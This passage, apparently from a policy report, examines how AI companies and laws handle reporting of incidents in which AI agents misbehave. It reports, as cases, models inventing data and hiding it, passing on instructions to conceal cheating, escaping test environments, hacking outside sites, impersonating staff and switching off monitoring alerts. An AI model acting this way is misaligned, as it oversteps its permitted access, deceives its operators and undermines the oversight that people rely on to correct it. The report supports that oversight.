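The framework therefore removes the old reason for silence but leaves the decision with the company. OpenAI acknowledged that its criteria could be more objective, and The Indian Express reported that it plans to develop better ones with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The framework also sets deadlines for simpler cases but no fixed timetable for complex investigations involving third parties, which will often include the incidents that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging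 Face breach would have been in this category.

The six reports released with the framework describe events in training or testing. In the oldest, from October 2025, a model could not find the data it needed, so it put a file on the internet without permission and tried to cite it as a source. In April 2026, a group of agents that were supposed to work only with local files shared some of those files over the public internet. Another model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. During training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to disregard OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating.

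OpenAI cautioned that the six cases did not show how often such cases occur, or the full range or severity of what the framework covers. A reader might otherwise assume that an uploaded file was about the worst that had happened, although the Hugging Face breach had occurred two months earlier.

### How incidents reach the public

Published reports probably cover a tiny share of all incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 26 September 2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Axios of at least tens of thousands of incidents across OpenAI and other companies, most not known to have caused real-world harm. The following month, OpenAI's page listed 19. If 10,000 of the incidents were OpenAI's (a number made up for illustration), it would have published about one in 500. The Axios figure is second-hand here, and a count that large probably includes many trivial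 events.

Publishing a selection of incident reports makes sense because nobody could read 10,000 of them, but readers would still need to know how many cases the company chose from and how it chose them. Anthropic's July disclosure came closer to this because it included the number of runs searched. Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is about 21 per million. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. Readers could then see how sensitive the rate was to a single case, since it rises to 28 per million if the fourth came from the same runs.

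Companies may choose to publish unflattering cases. OpenAI released its six reports four days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, a call that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported. In announcing the reports, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A company making that argument has a reason to publish alarming examples. At other times it may prefer reassuring ones, and outsiders cannot correct for either preference.

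Outside investigators report a different selection, because they can find only what leaves a public trace. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a web security service and a Portuguese web archive. They found failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national archives, along with aggressive probing of other US federal and state sites. They found no case in which an agent had reached non-public information.

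Outsiders also struggle to identify who runs the agents they find. Transluce could not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had previously traced to the company. An October 2026 entry in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of such findings, describes a pattern of newspaper searches and lists the model and operator as unknown. OpenAI could check its logs to determine whether the agents were its own.

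Still, outsiders have repeatedly uncovered information that companies had kept to themselves or had not yet found. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that Transluce found signs of agent activity from as early as 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face breach. Companies may also disclose information first because they might otherwise be found out, but the dates cannot show how often this has happened.

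Some patterns become visible only when several companies disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reported hacking incidents in tests overseen by the same contractor, the Israeli company Irregular. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. An Irregular spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Google's announcement came more than six weeks after Meta's.

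Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed the incidents on a configuration error and said the fix was simple and took less than a day. If he is right, the companies did not need months of secrecy while the fault was being fixed, though they may still have needed time to find the incidents. Lahav had published an 11,000-word blog post in August that did not explain what had gone wrong.

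### Those affected

Late notice harms the affected organisation more than it harms the public. An organisation that knows about an intrusion can check what the agent accessed, fix the weakness it used and save records before they are routinely deleted. Australia lost 84 days to do this. The delay probably did little damage, since officials said the portal held no individual medical information and the underlying Medicare systems were intact. But OpenAI could not have been sure of that on the government's behalf.

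OpenAI made matters worse by sending the notice to a public mailbox, and Albanese later expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Altman. In Philadelphia, a tip never reached a detective, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Companies have begun to treat notifying those affected by an incident as separate from publishing a report on it. Anthropic told the agencies involved in its October cases but left outside parties unnamed in its report, as some had asked. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reported that Anthropic also briefed the White House. OpenAI lets organisations affected by its older incidents decide whether it names them, and publishes a general account if they decline. These arrangements protect victims' reputations but make it harder for outsiders to check the company's version.

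AISI disclosed its own July incident in a similar order. It told the developer platform GitHub about the agents' actions before publishing anything, worked with it to notify users whom a model had contacted, and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic and OpenAI then published their own accounts, so readers could compare three descriptions of the same event. Anthropic's review, released on 23 October, openly acknowledged that its model Mythos 5 had been very difficult to redirect once the attack was under way.

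In November, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published an account of another case, in which it was the affected party. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October when agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff during an alignment test. No one's private data was exposed. Trajectory Labs, the company behind the test, also published a report, so readers can check the two accounts for disagreements. Both came out within two months of the events, sooner than in most of the cases in the table.

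### The companies' case for waiting

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began a review of past activity and found the Medicare incident. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the review covered 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and used AI to pick out material for people to examine. A search that large takes time, and most of what an automated system flags may be harmless.

A company that reports every suspicion could also do harm. A mistaken warning may lead an agency to shut down a service unnecessarily, and after several the agency may stop reading them carefully. An investigation can also change the understanding of who was affected. OpenAI was still notifying parties to the Hugging Face incident in September, seven weeks after first announcing it.

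These reasons justify delaying publication much more than delaying a private warning. Once OpenAI had identified the Medicare incident in August, it could have told the Australian government what it knew and that it was still investigating. The size of the logs explains why OpenAI took until August to find the incident, but not why it didn't send the e-mail until September. Lehane accepted this, saying the company should have been much faster.

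He also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to be told as soon as the company finds out. A single global policy would disappoint one group or the other.

On 13 October Singapore's Coordinating Minister for National Security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events as they happened. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore at once, but only when it was confident that an incident had occurred, and it named no deadline. This leaves most of the timing to OpenAI, which decides how much confidence is enough.

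Other governments have pressed for similar changes. Australia is working with OpenAI on formal reporting protocols. On 9 October, the Trump administration said it would require companies to notify affected parties. A month later, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that a US task force was still discussing national standards for reporting safety incidents.

OpenAI has said that it would support legislation or regulation on the subject, leading eventually to international standards, and that governments should set their own deadlines. Lehane compared the task to reporting software vulnerabilities, which has established norms. He said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline.

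## What does the law send to governments, and what to the public?

Some governments had set deadlines well before OpenAI called for them. California's reporting rules took effect in January 2026, and the European Union gained the power to enforce its own that August. In both places, companies publish general accounts of how they manage risk, while reports of serious incidents go to a public body that keeps them confidential.

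### California

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A company that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as a large developer and has extra duties.

Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the term covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's safety controls. The statute is narrower than this summary. It counts unauthorised access only if it leads to death or injury, and deception only if it happens outside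 a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A California Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A company has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report to Cal OES includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law does not require companies to report how many tasks their agents carried out or how much their monitors miss, so even a complete set of reports would not give an incident rate.

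Large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. They do this every three months, unless they notify Cal OES of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

The incident reports and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) noted that legislators may receive redacted versions. The law does not list affected organisations or foreign governments as recipients. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare portal intrusion to California, the state could have used this provision to inform the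 US federal government but not the Australian government.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A State of California register lists the first report as due on that date, so none had appeared by mid-November 2026. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

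The law also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a transparency report on its capabilities, limits and safety assessment results. The Assembly analysis notes that the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

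Publication still lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The accusation does not establish a violation, but nobody outside the government could make a similar complaint about a confidential report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but private citizens cannot sue under the law's reporting provisions.

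California may also let federal reporting replace its own. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards, and a company that follows it then counts as complying with California's incident rules. Because the federal rule need not require any report to California, the state could lose the information its annual report depends on.

### The European Union

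The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and any measures to correct them, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

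An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* points out that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be.

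A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, and following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

| What the incident involved | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
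| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Act obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. In practice, the Commission has confirmed that reports exist but has said little else about them. In September 2026, a spokesman acknowledged that OpenAI had sent a report on the German wiki but declined to say when, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

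European rules require companies to publish less about safety than California's do. The EU AI Act requires a public summary of the content used to train each model. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice also agreed to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details.

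The Commission can ask for information that no incident report would contain. It confirmed on 1 September that it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers. It can also fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

### New York and Illinois

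New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and issue annual reports. California allows 15 days for reporting, but a company in New York could investigate for weeks before determining that an incident had occurred.

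In 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first US law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's logs can check what the company might never report as an incident, such as how often its monitors miss misbehaviour. The public benefits directly only if someone publishes the findings.

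### Washington

The federal government has required reporting before. In January 2024, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make some developers send safety test results to the Commerce Department before releasing their models. The department declined to say which companies had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement in January 2025.

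In October 2026, Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies must disclose and remedy incidents. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports this, based on Axios's account.

The demand came after Anthropic admitted to the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's public report did not name the systems affected, but a State Department official described the applications to journalists, so details became public even though Anthropic had told the agency privately.

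At its first meeting, also in October, the task force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

By its 12 November meeting, the task force was offering companies incentives to report, a month after warning of unspecified consequences for those that failed to. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language report drawing on Bloomberg, describes a recommendation that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer. Officials thought the existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing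 important information.

Another legal protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to lapse in December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The act shields companies from some wiretapping and surveillance rules when they monitor their networks for threats, and it underpins their exchange of threat information with each other and the government.

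The most detailed federal instructions are voluntary. On 16 October, NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its definition of a control incident treats the AI system as the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment could cause a control incident without hacking anything. An agent that obeys malicious instructions planted by an outsider would not cause one, because someone told it what to do. The document defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident, whether or not it could have caused harm.

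The practices cover affected parties, the government and the public separately. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a company should notify every organisation whose systems its agents compromised, including those that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. After making any legally required report, it should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses and explain the unsanctioned actions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the company should also share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

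The practices cover near misses and incidents that harm nobody, which California's SB 53 does not. But they are voluntary, and a company that follows them can be less certain that its reports will stay secret than it would be under SB 53. The public can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, although an exemption for confidential commercial information would probably cover much of the material.

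Congress has considered stronger duties. CNA reported in September that one bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. The first would produce information about events, and the second could also produce figures on how well safeguards work.

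### Rules for investors and cyberattacks

Older laws that don't mention AI still require reports of some AI incidents. Of these, the securities rule on material cyber incidents requires the most public disclosure. A listed company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its likely effect on the business, in a public filing. The US attorney general can delay publication if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

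The rule fits misaligned agents poorly because it covers unauthorised events that endanger the listed company's own systems or data. An agent that broke into someone else's system might not trigger it.

If Anthropic went public, this rule would apply to it. It would also have to publish a prospectus describing the main risks to its business, and investors could sue over material misstatements. Companies may first submit a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially, but must publish it at least 15 days before they begin marketing the shares. A prospectus could give the public a legally binding account of how misalignment might hurt the company. It would not have to include the number of incidents unless investors needed that number to judge the risk.

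The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs companies in critical sectors, such as energy and banking, to report confidentially to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They must report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty depends on a final CISA rule that defines which companies are covered. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and regulators may not take action against a company using information obtained solely from its report. CISA must publish anonymised, aggregated findings every quarter.

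CIRCIA combines a safe harbour for those who report with pooled publication of their reports, but the reports come from the victims of attacks. A power company might report an intrusion without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, while the developer that could identify the agent from its own logs might have no duty to report.

Data protection law has the same limitation. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks, and European law has a similar duty. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* explains that the victim has the same obligations even if there is no human attacker. But these laws do not require a notice if an agent accesses no personal data.

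### The Hugging Face breach

Few of these rules clearly required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even though it involved hundreds of agents and was the best-known AI incident of the year.

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report the breach? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES |
| EU AI Act | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the Commission |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it had not taken effect |
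| Securities rule | No, because OpenAI was not a listed company |
| CIRCIA | Probably not, because the duty falls on organisations that suffer attacks |
| Data protection law | Hugging Face would have had the main duty, if the breach exposed personal data |
| White House demand | No, because it came three months later |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. No one was hurt, and there was no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out because the agents left an environment OpenAI had built to contain them, though getting out does not necessarily mean they deceived the company.

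The similar break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. California's first annual report could therefore leave out all of the year's well-publicised break-ins. OpenAI later asked the state to extend the law to conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

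The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it, but its spokesman would not describe their exchanges, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that a Commission official later said both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. OpenAI had announced its role a day after tracing the attack, so if the official meant that announcement, the Commission heard within about a day, sooner than the code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

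Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* doubted that the Act covered the breach. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, because it was already public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

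OpenAI later reported less consistently. It sent the Commission a report on the German wiki, but in September a spokesman told Euractiv that the company had submitted no formal report on the RubyGems intrusion. The AI Office knew about that intrusion and was in contact with OpenAI. Even when reporting is compulsory, an unclear threshold leaves much of the decision about whether to report to the company. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission later judged the voluntary accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and asked both for more information.

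On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the breach under other state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. He accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

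### Events and metrics

Nearly all of these rules concern events. None requires companies to regularly report a standard figure, such as incidents per million tasks, the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch, or the share of compute that goes to internal agents. A company with 60 misalignment incidents in a quarter, or even 600, might not have to file any incident reports with California if none of the incidents hurt anyone or came close to a catastrophe.

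The summaries of internal risk that California requires are the closest thing to regular reporting on unreleased models. Companies could include metrics in them, but each company chooses what to assess and how to measure it, so Cal OES may be unable to compare companies. The public transparency reports contain test results, but these describe a model at release and reveal little about what it later does inside the company. In the EU, the Commission could use its formal requests to ask several companies for the same figures. The figures would be comparable, but the confidentiality rules would limit what the Commission could publish.

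California's planned annual reports will include a yearly count of reported critical incidents. Because the threshold for a critical incident is high, the count is a poor guide to the rate of misalignment. A count of zero could mean that companies had controlled their models well, or that hundreds of incidents had fallen just short of the definition.

So far, an investigation has produced a more informative number than any of the reporting laws. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than four times the 19 on OpenAI's public page in October, although the two counts may rest on different definitions, and the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.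 Bonta also complained that OpenAI had not given details of dozens of the other incidents, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how serious the incidents were.

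## Do companies report less when reports are made public?

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state about far more cases than it had published. But OpenAI was answering a subpoena, so the gap does not show how much companies would report voluntarily if a government promised confidentiality. AI research offers little help, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that even work on how to support voluntary reporting is limited.

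Most of the evidence is about pilots, surgeons, carmakers and medical device makers. It suggests that publicity discourages reporting mainly when nobody else is likely to notice the event. When others can notice the event and the law requires a report, companies tend to keep reporting, but they may give less detail or change their behaviour to improve the figures.

### The incentive to report

Suppose a company finds an incident and can either report it or conceal it. Reporting costs something, such as lost customers or a lawsuit. Concealment carries a risk that someone finds out and the company pays a penalty. The company reports if

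cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

In an illustration with invented numbers, a public report costs the company 10, a confidential report costs it 2, and the penalty is 50.

| Chance of discovery | Expected penalty | Public reporting | Confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | Conceals | Reports |
| 0.3 | 15 | Reports | Reports |

With these costs, confidentiality changes the company's decision only when the chance of discovery is between 0.04 and 0.2. Above that range the company reports whether or not reports are made public, and below it the company conceals either way. At a chance of 0.1, a legislator could also get public reports by raising the penalty above 100.

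The company also decides how hard to look. Suppose 80 incidents occur every quarter and the monitors it needs for its ordinary work catch half of them. Better monitors would catch 75%, or 20 more incidents. Each extra incident is worth 6 to the company because it can fix the fault, and it pays no penalty for incidents it never knew about. Ignoring the price of the monitors, the company would then do the following:

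| Chance of discovery | Channel | Incidents found | Incidents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Public | 60 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Confidential | 60 | 60 |
| 0.3 | Public | 40 | 40 |
| 0.3 | Confidential | 60 | 60 |

When the chance of discovery is 0.3, the company reports everything it knows through either channel. But under public reporting, each extra incident that better monitors found would lose the company 10 and gain it only 6, so it does not buy them. Under strict enforcement, a company can therefore report honestly but choose to detect fewer incidents. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give some support for this outside the model. They cite legal research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records when they fear a court will see them.

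Both problems are worst when only the company can detect the event. Outsiders can learn of a car crash from the wreck, and usually from witnesses and a police report. But when OpenAI's agents switched off monitoring alerts during coding tasks, the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs. Public AI incident databases could not have replaced those logs, because they contain only what someone has reported publicly or submitted voluntarily, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains.

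For such events the chance of discovery may be close to zero, so even a confidential channel might receive few reports. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company found nothing or never looked. Confidentiality alone would not solve this. Someone else would have to be able to check, such as an auditor, an employee willing to speak up, or an examiner with the kind of access bank supervisors have.

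### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The best-known case for confidentiality comes from aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2017), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had received information about the United incident but had no way to share it with TWA.

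In May 1975 the FAA set up its own incident reporting programme. The NASA paper *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how the programme offered a limited waiver of disciplinary action to people who reported incidents promptly. It still received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would not work if the agency itself received the reports.

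NASA took over the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 and still runs it. NASA has no power to punish pilots or airlines, and it removes reporters' identities from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the annual number of reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, most of them from pilots. Wei and Heim put the total at over two million.

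This history suggests that trust in the recipient matters, because the FAA had already offered to waive punishment and received no reports. But the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity for the new system, so the recipient was not the only thing that changed. The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of candour, because it could have risen with the number of flights, and nobody knows how many incidents pilots kept to themselves.

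ASRS also keeps less information secret than confidential government reporting usually does. It withholds the pilot's identity but sends hazard alerts to the aviation community, so other airlines can learn about a hazard without knowing who reported it.

The railway industry copied the aviation system with much less success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential programme for reporting close calls, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part. Wei and Heim report that some of those later withdrew because they considered it ineffective. The design was much the same as in aviation, but railway companies had to opt in.

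### Individuals and companies

Much of the evidence for confidentiality concerns individuals. A pilot who misreads an instruction may fear losing a licence or a job, and NASA can remove most of that fear by deleting the pilot's name from the report. A frontier AI company also has to worry about competitors, customers, lawsuits and new regulation. Its reports are harder to anonymise because there are few such companies and an incident's technical details may identify the model.

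Other findings also concern individuals rather than companies. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, but a hospital's lawyers might disagree. Some airlines run their own reporting programmes, but the FAA's limited immunity from discipline under these programmes goes to the pilots, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*. Labour unions help to run the programmes, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions.

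According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), mandatory reporting typically applies to businesses, while members of the public can report voluntarily.

Protecting individuals could still make companies more candid. If an engineer can safely tell an outside body about an incident, the company is more likely to be found out. In the example above, raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the company report even when the report is public. Secrecy for employees can therefore support public reporting by their employer. OpenAI's framework does not go this far, since the company decides what to publish.

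### Who receives the reports, and must companies file them?

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems are meant both to punish past harm and to help people learn from mistakes, because the two aims require opposite designs. People are reluctant to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. The table shows the two common combinations.

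| | Mandatory reports to a regulator | Voluntary reports to a body without regulatory power |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Accountability | Learning |
| Usual events | Deaths and other serious harm | Near misses, hazards and lesser incidents |
| Example | Device makers reporting malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Pilots reporting to NASA |
| Main weakness | Companies exploit vague definitions | Companies may refuse to take part |

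Mandatory systems can produce a lot of information. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database came from device makers who were legally required to file them. But mandates usually cover only severe events, which are a small share of the total. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A mandate limited to serious harm would miss most of the incidents that safety researchers could learn from.

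Companies also respond to the exact wording of a mandate. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. A 2023 study by Kesari found that complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. It also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. The complaints came from consumers, so companies could not lower the numbers just by reporting less.

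Wei and Heim write that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad, while a body without regulatory power faces less of that pressure. But they doubt that the voluntary aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical information. A close partnership between the industry and its regulator could also lead the regulator to serve the industry's interests.

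### Companies that had to report

The closest thing to a comparison of secret and public reports by companies comes from the FDA's reporting rules for medical devices. Device makers must report injuries and malfunctions to the agency, which normally publishes each report in a database called MAUDE. From 1997, the FDA let some makers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead, and it did not include these summaries in MAUDE.

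The FDA originally allowed summaries to reduce its staff's workload. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes about 15 staff members facing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical. Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the summaries freed staff to look for new dangers. The agency granted 108 exemptions in all.

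At least 1.1 million incidents went into the hidden database between 2016 and the KFF Health News investigation. In 2016, companies filed 84 public reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the hidden database. A surgeon whose stapler had locked up during an operation searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. A former device company manager said that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports.

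Medtronic kept reporting problems with its surgical staples (a separate product from the staplers) after it lost the exemption that had kept reports secret. It reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption ended. This is evidence that companies don't stop reporting once the public can see, but it is limited. KFF Health News did not give the hidden total for staples, so Medtronic might have reported even more in secret. Reporting was also compulsory, and surgeons could see the failures. In the model's terms, the chance of discovery was probably high enough to make confidentiality unnecessary.

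The reports also had less effect while they were hidden. The FDA had been receiving non-public stapler reports for nearly 20 years, and one of its officials had published an article about the injuries in 2004. The agency began a safety review soon after the KFF Health News story and later reclassified the devices to increase oversight. The timing suggests that publicity influenced the regulator as well as the companies.

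The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and posted its data for the previous two decades. According to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, the release contained more than six million reports. Breast implant makers alone had used summary reporting for more than 350,000 apparent injuries.

Companies can also respond to publicity by asking the regulator to withhold parts of their reports. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required carmakers to report certain crashes that happen while an automated system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA publishes the reports, but under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating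 in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

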